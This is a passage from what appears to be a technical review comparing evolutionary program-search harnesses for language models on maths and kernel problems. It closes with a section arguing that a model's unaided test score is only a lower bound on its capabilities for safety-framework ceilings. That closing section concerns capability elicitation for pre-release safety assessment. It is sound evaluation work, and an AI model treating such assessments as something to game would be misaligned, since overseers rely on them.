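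It is also easy to reason in a circle by deciding that a task needs many steps after seeing the search win. The number of steps depends on the model too, because a stronger model can make several changes in one answer. A fairer test would first estimate how often the model makes each necessary change, separately and together, and then use those rates to predict which method wins. The two-step example did this with invented rates, but none of these studies measured real ones.

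## The full database against simpler loops

Showing the model its earlier programs helps on some problems, but a search needs to store only one program to do this. Islands, archives and variety rules are useful only if they produce better programs than a simple loop, or equally good ones with fewer model calls. Earlier tests don't settle whether they do. FunSearch still found large sets when all its programs shared one island, and Gideoni and colleagues' random loop did about as well as ShinkaEvolve. Four other studies compare simple and elaborate loops more directly.

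### Keeping one program

Hill Sampling, the method introduced in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* in September 2026, stores only the best program so far, called the incumbent, and its score. Each round has three steps:

1. The frozen model writes N separate edits of the incumbent.
2. The evaluator runs each edit once.
3. If the best edit scores at least as well as the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

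Let xₜ be the incumbent in round t, bₜ its score, and y the best of the N edits, with score s(y). The update rule is

(xₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) = (y, s(y)) if s(y) ≥ bₜ, and (xₜ, bₜ) otherwise.

Suppose the incumbent scores 2.60 on the 26 circles and the best of 64 edits scores 2.61. That edit becomes the new incumbent, and the loop discards the other 63, even if one of them scored 2.55 with a more promising idea. A MAP-Elites grid might have kept that program. The loop also accepts ties so that it can move between equally good programs. It never reruns the incumbent, so a program that makes random choices keeps its score even if the score was lucky.

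The researchers tested the method on three problems, with a different open model for each and three runs per method. One version made 64 edits per round. The other made 512 and ran for an eighth as many rounds, so both wrote the same number of programs. The best scores came from the version with 512. On the first two problems, those runs also gave programs more time than most of the comparisons did:

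| Problem | Model | Programs per run in the comparisons | Best score | AlphaEvolve | Programs written by the time of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles (higher is better) | gpt-oss-20b | 12,800 | 2.63598308 | 2.63586 | 7,168 |
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 5,120 | 0.380898 | 0.380923 | 35,840 |
| Sums and differences (higher is better) | OLMo-3.1-32B | 38,400 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1,024 |

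The circle packing took four and a half hours on eight H100 processors. It beats the best score in an earlier paper by less than a hundred-millionth, so the claim of a new state of the art is almost meaningless. The more important result is that a loop with one stored program reached the record packing without the usual expert prompt and starting program.

The loop may have needed no archive because much of the variety is inside the winning program, which tries 128 starting layouts and passes each one to the solver SLSQP. That takes time, and this run allowed each program 100 seconds instead of the usual 5.

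The result on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem needs a stricter check because both of the published evaluator's error margins are larger than the improvement. The result improves on AlphaEvolve's bound by about 0.000025, but the evaluator accepts a reported score that differs from the recomputed one by 0.0001, and a function whose area is wrong by 0.001.

On the sums and differences problem, all the methods tied, each reaching the same top score in at least one run. The starting program searches only whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are spread over a far larger range. In a separate run, the researchers removed the starting program, switched to gpt-oss-20b, allowed more time and told the model that the known solution is sparse. The score rose to about 1.147, or 99% of AlphaEvolve's. Because they made all four changes at once, it is unclear which helped most, but the original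 tie probably reflects a bad starting point more than equally good methods.

Repeated sampling, which here means always editing the original program, did worse than Hill Sampling on circle packing. Its average on minimum overlap was high, but none of its runs matched the best Hill Sampling run. Storing one good program therefore clearly helped on only one of the three problems.

The researchers also tried changing the model's weights with a method called evolution strategies. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model, scores the programs they write, and shifts the weights towards the copies that did well. On circle packing this raised the average score but lowered the best score, which is the only one that counts in a search for records. Random changes to the weights without any learning produced a higher best score, and repeated sampling from the unchanged model produced a higher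 one still.

### Adding parts of the database

On the minimum-overlap problem, the researchers added features to the loop to see whether any of them improved it:

- dividing the edits among several of the best programs, or adding random or dissimilar ones to the group;
- putting several of the best programs into the same prompt;
- keeping 64 separate populations that develop for four rounds before merging;
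- showing the model what the stored program printed when it ran.

None of these gave a significant advantage, and all of them lowered the score. This is the most direct evidence against islands and variety rules, but the choice of problem favours the simple loop. Most of this testing used minimum overlap because it needs the fewest rounds of improvement. At the standard budget, batches of 512 allow only ten rounds, so populations that merge every four rounds would merge twice. Variety should help most when a greedy loop gets stuck, which has little time to happen in ten rounds.

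*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* also compares its results with other systems' published scores instead of running those systems with the same models, so it can't show how well a full database would have done with the same budget.

### Removing parts of CodeEvolve

Assumpção and colleagues instead started with a full system, CodeEvolve, and removed parts. They ran the full system and two reduced versions three times each with the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. The plain evolution version still alternated between refining and exploring but lacked CodeEvolve's own additions. The version without evolution always used the initial prompt and program.

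Only the full version beat AlphaEvolve's score of 2.93794 on the 32-circle packing problem. Plain evolution could match the full version on the 26-circle problem, but it needed more than twice as many evaluations.

The result for 32 circles is less certain than it sounds. Elsewhere in the paper, Assumpção and colleagues list three runs of the full version, which work out to about 2.9396, 2.9334 and 2.9396. The second is below AlphaEvolve's score. If the ablation had the same outcome, the full version succeeded in two of three runs and plain evolution in none. Even if the two versions were equally good, two successes in six runs would both go to the full version one time in five.

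The evidence is stronger across all nine tasks in the study. The full version had the best single result on every task and the best average on seven. The main text reports the best average on all nine, but the appendix lists two exceptions. If the three versions were equally good, the full one would have the best single result on every task in only about one in 20,000 studies. The full set of components therefore very probably helps. But it includes evolved prompts and a record of each program's ancestors, so its success isn't evidence that the archive or the islands in particular help.

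Assumpção and colleagues tested some of the parts separately, again on 32 circles:

| Part | Beat AlphaEvolve's score | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | MAP-Elites (irregular cells did best) | a plain list of the highest-scoring programs |
| Migration | between neighbouring islands in a ring | between all islands, or none |
| Programs in the prompt | other good programs, with or without ancestors | the parent and its ancestors only |

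This table supports both MAP-Elites and islands, provided the islands don't exchange programs too freely. It also contradicts the paper's statement that no single component is enough, because other good programs in the prompt were enough without the ancestors, though the archive and islands were still in place. Like the main comparison, each row is weak evidence because it comes from so few runs.

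Assumpção and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with the same model, the same evaluation budget and ten islands:

| System | 26 circles, average | 26 circles, best | 32 circles, average | 32 circles, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.476 | 2.616 | 2.532 | 2.695 |
| OpenEvolve | 2.550 | 2.625 | 2.849 | 2.932 |
| CodeEvolve | 2.6358 | 2.6360 | 2.9375 | 2.9396 |

All three systems have islands, yet their scores differ widely. Islands alone therefore don't guarantee a high score, and how a system uses its stored programs may matter more. CodeEvolve's developers also know their own system best, which could account for some of its lead.

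For packing 26 circles, the full database may save model calls without raising the final score. CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's score after about 900 calls, which cost roughly $6. Hill Sampling found its best packing after thousands of programs, but it may have passed AlphaEvolve's score much earlier, it used a different model, and it wasn't designed to save calls. None of these studies ran Hill Sampling on 32 circles, where keeping only one program might fail.

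CodeEvolve makes programs in two ways, refining and exploring. In its logs for 32 circles, refining improved 13% of the parents in the best quarter of the population. Exploring, which chooses parents at random and rewrites the prompt, improved none of those parents but 42% of those in the weakest quarter. Exploring can therefore help only indirectly, by turning weak programs into ones worth refining or showing to the model.

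### What the prompt has to contain

A prompt usually contains both earlier programs and their scores. *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) tested which of these the model needs, using OpenEvolve's database on five tasks with gpt-5-mini and o3-mini. In one version, the database still chose the best programs, but the prompt left out their scores. In another, the prompt included the scores, but the system chose programs at random from the whole history.

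The table also includes two simpler methods from the same paper, one that repeatedly edits the best program and one that samples independently. Each task has its own scale, and higher is better:

| Task | Standard | Scores hidden | Random programs | One program | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizing unknown functions | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 | 2.262 | 0.416 |
| Packing 11 hexagons | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 | 0.851 | 0.491 |
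| Fitting a formula to data | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 | 2.955 | 1.853 |
| Solving large systems of equations | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| Fast image filtering | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 | 0.804 | 0.804 |

Hiding the scores lowered the results by less than 3%, except for one that improved slightly. Choosing programs at random lowered the results by 9% to 46%. On the formula task, the score is measured in powers of ten, so the drop from 3.265 to 2.576 means the error was about five times as large. So the evaluator's scores matter mainly for choosing programs. The model can learn from a good program without knowing exactly how good it is, which fits FunSearch's success with prompts that contained no scores.

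The standard database also beat the one-program loop on all five tasks, but it used 1.3 to 3.3 times as many tokens. The one-program loop might have caught up with more tokens. Jiang and colleagues report only the best of three runs for these methods, so it's unclear how much the results vary from run to run.

The independent-sampling column is less reliable. On the hexagon task, 0.491 is the score of the starting program, which places the hexagons loosely inside a larger hexagon with sides of length 8. Apparently no sample improved on it. The paper also lists identical token counts for independent sampling with two different pairs of models on all five tasks. That would almost never happen, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

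### When choosing at random works

Gideoni and colleagues also chose stored programs at random, yet their loop did well. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. Jiang and colleagues found that choosing the best programs worked better than choosing at random. Their random version still scored higher than independent sampling on four of the five tasks, although that baseline is doubtful. Both studies are consistent with most earlier programs helping and good ones helping more.

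The random choices also came from different pools. Gideoni and colleagues' loop draws only on working programs from the previous batch of 20, so an example is never more than 39 calls old. A random draw from the whole history keeps bringing back the first, crude programs. The average age of its examples grows throughout the run, reaching 40 iterations after 80. The batch loop ignores scores, but it removes broken and outdated programs, and its regular restarts keep a bad line of programs from lasting long.

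Model strength probably matters too. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the programs for the batch loop, came close to the record for 26 circles even without stored programs. If most of a model's programs are good, choosing among them at random does little harm, but with weaker models a random example is more likely to be a poor one. No study has changed the pool and the model separately, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

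### More structure around the loop

A harness can also add structure by making the model reason about its results. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that follows the steps of the scientific method. The agent states a hypothesis and predicts the score before writing a program, then compares the result with the prediction. When progress stops, a second agent suggests a different way of seeing the problem.

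The task was to write a program that finds short DNA patterns to which proteins bind. The score is the chance that a pattern found by the program rates a real binding sequence above a decoy. Smith tested ten versions of the loop with the model GLM-4.7, running each version ten times. The comparison used separate sessions of the same agent, each starting fresh. These are the average scores after 15 evaluated programs:

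| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Minimal loop, which sees the task, the starting program and its last attempt | 0.890 |
| Loop without the scientific steps | 0.846 |
| Best of 15 separate sessions | 0.846 |
| Full structure | 0.794 |

The full structure did worse than separate sessions, even though one of its runs used about 111 million tokens and 15 sessions used about 15 million in total. Only about half of the actual scores fell inside its predicted range.

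With ten runs per version, the study can reliably detect differences of about 0.063 or more between two versions. That is enough to distinguish the minimal loop from the full structure, but not to rank most of the versions in between. Smith had preregistered the prediction that removing parts would not help, so the finding that it did is exploratory, and it comes from one task and one model.

The minimal loop's advantage also disappeared on 53 sets of real DNA data that the search had not used. The best program from the full structure scored 0.877, the best from separate sessions 0.876 and the best from the minimal loop 0.874. Smith picked these programs by their scores on the new data, which nobody could do in advance. Programs with almost perfect scores on the original benchmark often did badly on the new data, so the loop had partly exploited the benchmark.

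Smith ran the open evolutionary systems on the same task. The best programs from OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve both scored 0.862, and the best from ShinkaEvolve scored 0.856. A full database therefore gave no visible advantage on new data. But Smith tested 197 programs from the separate sessions and only 36 from the evolutionary systems and their variants, and a larger group is more likely to contain an exceptional program.

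These results are evidence against filling the prompt with hypotheses, predictions and notes. They are much weaker evidence about islands and archives, which affect what the model sees but don't require it to write anything extra. Like Hill Sampling, the minimal loop carries one program forward, but it carries the latest one instead of the best.

### Which parts have support

Favouring good programs has the broadest support. It helped on all five of DeltaEvolve's tasks, and on circle packing, working from even a single good program was better than repeatedly editing the original. Removing this preference may do little harm when the model is strong and the loop regularly discards old programs.

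There is evidence that showing the model several good programs helps with packing 32 circles and with DeltaEvolve's tasks, where the searches were fairly small. It didn't help on minimum overlap, and a loop that stored only one program reached the record for packing 26 circles after generating thousands of programs. A larger selection of examples may matter most when there are few model calls, but none of the studies tested this by varying the number of calls.

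The evidence for MAP-Elites and migration between islands comes mainly from one packing problem, with three runs per version. With the full system, two of the three runs beat AlphaEvolve. If a version without the archive succeeded in one run in three, researchers would need about 35 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. CodeEvolve's best run on 32 circles cost $2.10 with Qwen3-Coder-30B, so all 70 runs would cost about $150.

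## How the gain depends on the model

A better model usually scores higher both with and without stored programs. The database's value is the difference between those two scores, so it can grow or shrink as the model improves, depending on which score rises more. Measuring that change requires testing a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without stored programs, on the same task and budget. Most studies report only two of these four results, usually those for both models with the database.

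### FunSearch with two models and with none

FunSearch found the full admissible set I(15, 10) in two of five runs with Codey and in none of five with StarCoder, a 15-billion-parameter model. If the two models were equally good, both successes would still come from the Codey runs 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that Codey is better. The sets found with StarCoder were large enough to beat the old bound on the capacity of cap sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues conclude that FunSearch works with any model that has learned to write code well enough.

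The hand-written random edits stayed on a plateau even after more than 50 million programs, about twenty times as many as either model wrote in a run. The results were still better than Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected, which they credit to the skeleton and the evolutionary process. On this task, a longer search with the database couldn't make up for very poor edits, but the gap between the two competent models was small. The researchers tried independent sampling only with Codey, their default model, so it isn't known whether StarCoder gained more or less from the database.

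### Cheap and expensive models in AlphaEvolve

The white paper's evidence that AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger models is one ablation on matrix multiplication. Novikov and colleagues replaced the mixture of Gemini models with a single small model, and the average score fell. The change removes both the stronger model and the variety that comes from using two, so losing either could explain the drop. They didn't test the small model without evolution.

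Extra calls to a cheap model can replace a better model on an easy problem, but not always on a hard one. Georgiev and colleagues ran a cheap model 50 times on the peak problem and an expensive one 20 times. The expensive model cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so the evaluator had to test twice as many programs, but if the calls were of similar length, they still cost 7 to 15 times less in total. On harder problems the cheap model tends to need even more calls, and for Nikodym sets it never found the most elaborate constructions.

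They also found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper, weaker one. They suspect that the weaker model adds variety. A database lets an odd program from the weaker model become the parent of a good one from the stronger model.

### Training the model during the search

Some systems keep the database and also update the model's weights during the search, so both θ and D are indexed by t. Only the frozen versions used as controls give frozen-model results, but comparing the two versions helps to show how much more a better-adapted model gains from a database.

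Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, enlarged OpenEvolve's database to 10,000 programs and added reinforcement learning. In each step, the model writes 16 programs for each of 32 parents, and training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. They used two open models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, and ran each version three times. These are the average scores:

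| Task | Better | Model | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles | higher | 1.5 billion | 2.099 | 2.350 |
| | | 8 billion | 2.63595 | 2.63598 |
| Third autocorrelation problem | lower | 1.5 billion | 1.677 | 1.641 |
| | | 8 billion | 1.549 | 1.521 |
| Matrix with a large determinant | higher | 1.5 billion | 0.492 | 0.481 |
| | | 8 billion | 0.552 | 0.570 |
| Flatness of f∗f | higher | 8 billion | 0.942 | 0.944 |

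(The third autocorrelation problem is a relative of the peak and flatness problems.)

The frozen runs produced three times as many programs as the trained runs with the smaller model, and about one and a half times as many with the larger. The trained runs still did better in six of the seven comparisons. The exception was the determinant task, where the smaller model averaged slightly higher when frozen, although Wang and colleagues write that training always does better.

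On the 26 circles, training raised the smaller model's average by 0.25 and the larger model's by 0.00003, about twice what the evaluator's tolerance of 10⁻⁶ can add by itself. The larger model had almost no room left to improve, while the smaller one had plenty that the database alone didn't help it use. After 307,200 programs per run, the frozen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2.10, while Gideoni and colleagues got 2.632 from Gemini 2.5 Pro for $20 without any stored programs.

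Wang and colleagues then took the smaller model's weights from partway through a training run on circle packing, froze them and started a new search. This search improved faster than one with the original weights and ended with a better packing. The same weights also raised average scores on other tasks that were not used in the training. A better frozen model therefore got better results with the same kind of database. It is unknown how much the training had improved the model's results without a database.

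TTT-Discover comes closer to the full set of four results. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time, in 50 steps of 512 answers, for about $500 per run. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a search for records needs only one excellent answer. Their training rule therefore weights an answer with reward R in proportion to

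e^(βR),

where a larger β favours the best answers more strongly. With β = 20, for example, an answer with a reward of 1.0 counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of 0.9. The system adjusts β during training.

They also gave the frozen model the same 25,600 attempts, once as independent samples and once with OpenEvolve:

| Problem | Better | Frozen, independent samples | Frozen, OpenEvolve | Trained | AlphaEvolve |
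|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap | lower | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 |
| Peak of f∗f | lower | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 | 1.50317 |
| Flatness of f∗f | higher | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |

The trained model beat the frozen model on all three problems, whether the frozen model was used with OpenEvolve or sampled independently. With the frozen model, OpenEvolve beat independent sampling on two problems and lost on the third. That comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenEvolve, because its prompts grew so long that many answers hit the context limit before finishing.

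On the minimum overlap problem, independent samples from a later open model beat AlphaEvolve's 2025 bound, which was found using a mixture of Gemini 2.0 models and a database of programs. The open model used no database, just many attempts with a time limit of ten minutes per program. If this happened on most problems, stored programs would matter less with each new model. But on the peak problem, the same model without a database didn't reach the record that stood before AlphaEvolve.

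The most informative test used a different task, writing a fast GPU kernel for an operation in the protein-folding system AlphaFold. Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched training and stored solutions on and off separately. These are the running times of the best kernels, in microseconds:

| | No stored solutions | Stored solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained model | 5,274 | 1,203 |

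Stored solutions made the frozen model's best kernel 2.6 times as fast. Training without them barely helped. Combining the two made the kernel 4.4 times as fast as training alone did, and it beat the best human entry, which took 1,371 microseconds. On this task, the trained model therefore gained more from stored solutions than the frozen one did. Each figure comes from a single run, but differences this large are unlikely to be luck alone. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their trained model, when it began every attempt from the same initial program, did worse than the frozen model with a database.

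Changing the weights doesn't always help. In the tests in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, it raised the average score for 26 circles but lowered the best score. The kernel result also has limited relevance to ordinary model upgrades, because a model trained on one kernel has learned about that kernel, while a new general model is better at many things at once, including writing a complete solution in one answer.

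### Agents that run their own experiments

In the standard loop, the model sees a program's score only after the evaluator has run it. An agent, a model that can use tools over many steps, can test ideas before submitting anything. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts one such agent in charge of each of three islands. The agent keeps a running conversation, edits a program and submits it up to 30 times. Before each submission, it can write and run up to ten experiments. A MAP-Elites archive stores the programs, and the agent can read those from other islands. The control (No-analysis) is identical except that the agent can't run experiments.

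They tested both on two tasks. In bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and the score is the percentage of extra bins used above a theoretical minimum. In job scheduling, the program decides which job a free machine does next, and the score is the delay relative to a published rule. Lower is better on both, and each figure is the average of five runs, with the cost of model calls in brackets:

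| Task | Model | With experiments | No-analysis | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42 ($1.08) | 5.54 ($0.42) | 5.74 ($3.06) |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46 ($4.48) | 6.30 ($0.56) | 5.54 ($0.69) |
| | Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70 ($3.69) | 5.98 ($0.34) | 6.13 ($1.10) |
| Job scheduling | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.840 ($0.60) | 0.970 ($0.10) | 0.911 ($1.84) |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.847 ($1.47) | 0.928 ($0.14) | 0.931 ($0.48) |
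| | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.820 ($1.72) | 0.981 ($0.13) | 0.978 ($0.64) |

Experiments improved the average in all six cases, and the improvement held on new instances. Without experiments, the agent (No-analysis) did no better than OpenEvolve overall, so the benefit came from testing ideas rather than from the long conversation. The full system and No-analysis had the same number of submissions but different budgets. At equal cost, experiments still helped on bin packing, but No-analysis was ahead at first in job scheduling. Peng and colleagues didn't check whether No-analysis could catch up if it spent as much as the full system.

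One run shows what the experiments replaced. The starting program for bin packing, Best Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. The agent generated 400 test sequences and found that 58% of the wasted space was in gaps smaller than 20 units, which no item can fill. It then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free will eventually waste, and wrote a rule that puts an item of size s in the bin with the largest

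U(L) − U(L − s).

Below 20 units, U(L) is L. Above 20, the estimates were mostly between 7 and 11, so 9 is a typical value. Suppose an item of size 50 could go into a bin with 65 units free or one with 100. The first bin would be left with a useless gap of 15 and would score 9 − 15 = −6. The second would have 50 units free and would score 9 − 9 = 0. The new rule therefore chooses the second bin, whereas Best Fit chooses the first. After the agent had tuned the estimates, its first submission lowered the score from 6.55 to 5.39. An ordinary search might have needed many stored programs to get that far.

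Another test shows more clearly how experiments can replace submissions. Agents had to recover an equation for population growth that contains an unknown frequency. With experiments, two of the three agents scanned possible frequencies and submitted the right equation on their first try. Without experiments, an agent tried frequencies one submission at a time and found the equation on its 107th. Across twelve such equations, the full system made 316 submissions and recovered eleven, some with negligible extra terms. No-analysis made 3,988 submissions and recovered six, at nearly twice the cost. Each system ran only once per equation.

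All this reduces the need for submissions, but it doesn't show that the database is unnecessary, because both versions had one. Peng and colleagues don't determine how much of the evolutionary structure an agent needs. They also used only small, inexpensive models, so the effect of experiments with stronger models is unknown.

### Records without an evolutionary database

On August 6, 2026, the technology company Cognizant announced that an agent built on Claude had improved a record set in 2011 for packing 27 circles in a square. According to Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026), the sum of the radii rose 0.023%, from 2.685350 to 2.685979. The gain came from replacing two equal circles on either side of a diagonal with one larger circle on the diagonal.

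In each short cycle, the agent changed its solver, tested it, recorded the result and started again from the saved code. It had a version history but no islands, archive or rule for choosing parents. The solver it wrote tries many random layouts of the centres and computes the exact best radii for each layout, a step that also helped repeated sampling on 26 circles.

The researchers later ran every saved version of the solver fifty times. The version from the first cycle, which had cost about $2.48, could already reach the record packing. Roughly $12 of further work raised the success rate per attempt from 10% to 14%, or from five successes in fifty runs to seven. Cognizant concludes that the ability came from the model and that the loop made it reliable. But even the gain in reliability is doubtful, because more than half the time, two equally good solvers would differ by at least two successes.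 If the gain is real, running the first solver about 43% more often would give the same chance of success without any more model calls.

This is the clearest case in which the stored work added little. But the first cycle was more than a single answer from the unaided model. An agent can write, run and revise a program several times within one cycle, so some of the search may have happened in the first. The case also covers only one packing, and the solver fell short of the records for larger numbers of circles.

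Jason Liang, who led the experiment, also studied a similar loop in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026). The researchers had Claude Opus 5 improve a packing solver over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. They changed only a short statement of values in the agent's instructions and ran each version ten times. On numbers of circles that the agent hadn't worked on, runs with a statement favouring bold changes over safe adjustments beat runs without a statement in about 80% of pairings. Runs with a statement favouring caution did not clearly differ from runs without one. How far a model gets thus depends on its instructions as well as its ability, so a comparison between models has to keep the instructions the same.

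A project called Discovery Loop used Claude Fable 5.1 to break ten more packing records, for sizes between 101 and 114 circles, at a cost of $27.72. The loop keeps one solver and shows it to the model with the scores and the last 12 ideas. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* reports gains of 2.4% to 5.4%. However, the starting solver had beaten all ten records before the first paid call. Across the twelve sizes tested, the final packings exceed the old records by a total of 2.59, of which 2.00 came from the starting solver. The model's first five turns added 0.57 for $4.96, and its last nine added 0.02 for $22.76. The records are therefore mainly evidence that few people had worked on those sizes.

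On its second turn, the model wrote a solver that keeps a pool of its best packings. On its fifth, it wrote one that improves packings on separate islands and moves good ones between them. The harness had no evolutionary database, but the model had put a small evolutionary search inside the program, where each step takes a fraction of a second of computing instead of requiring a model call.

### Less needed or more useful

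These results could mean that stronger models do more of the search themselves, by reasoning, experimenting or writing a search into the program, so the database adds less. The 27-circle solver and the independent samples for minimum overlap support this reading. The results could also mean that stronger models achieve more with the same database, as the kernel test and the reuse of trained weights suggest.

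Both can be true, as an extension of the earlier two-step example shows. The table again assumes 200 calls, but it varies the chance of making each change and adds a target that needs four changes:

| Chance of making each change | Two changes: loop | Two changes: independent | Four changes: loop | Four changes: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 2% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 20 | over 99% | 39% | 99% | 0.1% |
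| 1 in 5 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 27% |

For the target with two changes, the loop's advantage disappears once the model makes each change one time in five. For the target with four, the advantage grows from 14 percentage points to 99 as the model improves, then falls to 73 for the strongest model. A better model makes the search unnecessary on easy targets and more productive on hard ones. Real changes are not independent or equally difficult, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

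This would explain why the search looks less and less useful on circle packing, the most popular test. Strong models already come close to the record without stored programs, so no method can add much. The peak problem and the GPU kernel left more room for improvement, and stored solutions helped a much newer model than FunSearch's on both.

To separate the two readings, researchers would have to run several models of increasing strength with and without stored programs, at equal cost, on tasks that still have room for improvement. They would also have to measure how often each model makes a useful change to a given parent program, and how often it reaches the same result from scratch. The kernel test has the right design but only one run per version, and its stronger model is the same model after training on the task. Oved and colleagues tested three models both ways, but those models come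 from different companies and aren't clearly ordered by strength. None of these studies makes the comparison with a frontier model from 2026. Cost is not the main obstacle, since ten runs each of two models, with and without stored programs, would cost about $600 if each run cost the roughly $15 that Cognizant spent on its solver.

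## What the gain says about ceilings set by testing the model alone

Before releasing a new model, a developer tests whether it could do anything that calls for extra safeguards, such as carrying out AI research without people. To release it without those safeguards, the developer needs evidence that it can't, so the tests have to support a ceiling, a claimed upper limit on what the model can do. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk, because it should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm.

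A low test score is weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because the harness may have lacked something the model needed or the testers may have stopped too soon. The original tests on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU kernels, used a minimal harness and spent less than $1 per problem. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes a more thorough attempt by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which took about four engineer-weeks. METR concluded that the original tests had shown only a small fraction of what the models could do. It also removed or changed some poor tasks, added 14 harder ones and timed the kernels differently, so the harness isn't the only difference between the two sets of published scores. Still, four weeks of work costs far less than faster kernels are worth, even to a small AI project, so a company that wanted them would probably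 try at least as hard.

### Why a score is a lower bound

Write S(θ, h, b) for the best valid score that a model with weights θ reaches with harness h and budget b. An assessor measures this for one harness h₀ and one budget b₀. If other people could spend up to B, and b₀ is no more than B, then

S(θ, h₀, b₀) ≤ max S(θ, h, b), over all harnesses h and all budgets b up to B.

A ceiling U is the claim that the right-hand side is at most U. The assessor has measured only the left-hand side, and even a very low value there doesn't put an upper limit on the right-hand side.

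Any claim about a model's ceiling has to include the budget B. A model that samples its text gives every possible program some probability, unless the software discards the least likely tokens. With unlimited attempts and a sound evaluator, even a weak model would eventually write the best program that fits in one answer. A ceiling is therefore a claim about what the model can do within a practical budget, and the harness strongly affects how much it can do within that budget.

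### Three figures for the same weights

An assessor can report three figures for the same model and task:

| Figure | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| One attempt | how well the model does when a user asks once |
| Best of many independent attempts | what a user can get by asking repeatedly and keeping the best answer |
| Best known search | the highest valid score anyone has obtained from these weights by any method |

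The gap between one attempt and many varies. In an average attempt at Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of the challenges Anthropic used, and within 30 attempts it solved all of them. The gap was wider for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the Heilbronn problem, where a single attempt usually failed, many attempts gave a usable score, and a search did better still.

If a model solves a task in 3 out of 1,000 attempts on average, an assessment with 30 attempts has a 91% chance of recording no successes. A user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and needs only an evaluator that can recognize it.

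The best known search also gives only a lower bound, because someone may find a better method or spend more. Gideoni and colleagues had some samples beyond their $20 budget. Including them improved independent sampling's result on the peak problem from 1.535 to 1.529, and the minimal loop's result on sums and differences from 1.1178 to 1.1216.

### The argument

The case against taking the model's own score as a ceiling has three premises:

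1. The search leaves the model's weights unchanged.
2. On some tasks, a search gets a higher valid score than the same model got when tested alone.
3. A ceiling on what people can do with the model has to hold for searches as well.

If the search beats the model alone on a task, even once and by a small margin, the score of the model alone is not a ceiling for that task. This doesn't show whether the score is a ceiling on tasks where no search has won, or how far above the score the real limit lies.

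The gain also doesn't show that the model already contained the better program, since the evaluator, the numerical solver and hours of processor time all contributed. This matters much more to someone rating the model itself than to someone who wants to know what other people could do with it.

### Budget, and help from people

Much of the gain might come from a larger budget and appear even without a database. The earlier comparisons partly support this. With equal token budgets, the search beat independent sampling by more than 5% in only three of 15 cases. For most of those tasks, an assessor could have come close to the search's result by taking the best of several thousand independent attempts. But a test with one attempt, or with 30, could still have set the ceiling far too low. Whether the gain comes from the budget or the database affects which harness the assessor should use, but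 doesn't change the conclusion.

The assessor also can't know in advance which tasks are the exceptions. On the Heilbronn problem, independent sampling had nearly stopped improving while the search was more than 20% ahead, so a flat curve shows only the limit of the method that produced it.

Another objection is that people supply the evaluator, the formulation and often a hint, so the result is partly theirs. How much their help matters depends on the task. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, removing the initial prompt and program didn't lower the best score on the 26-circle problem, but removing the initial program made results on the minimum overlap problem substantially worse.

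Whether that help belongs in the test depends on which danger the assessor is concerned about, so a claim about a model's ceiling has to specify who else takes part. If the concern is a skilled person using the model, the test should include skilled help, since that person would supply it. A model working by itself would have to write its own evaluator and choose its own formulation, and most records from evolutionary search provide little evidence of whether it can.

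The way a task is formulated can also impose a ceiling that looks like the model's, so when several methods reach the same score, the limit may be in the task. On the uncertainty inequality, three methods reached the same final score, and all three beat it once Gideoni and colleagues allowed a larger class of functions.

### Tiny margins and unreliable scores

Many of the published records beat the previous ones by very little, but these margins compare one search with another. The error in a ceiling estimated from the model alone depends on how much the search improves on the unaided model, which can be much more. On the 26-circle packing problem, the search with gpt-5-mini beat the model alone by only about 4%, but that is more than fifty times AlphaEvolve's improvement on the old record. Whether 4% matters depends on how close the model is to a level that would trigger safeguards.

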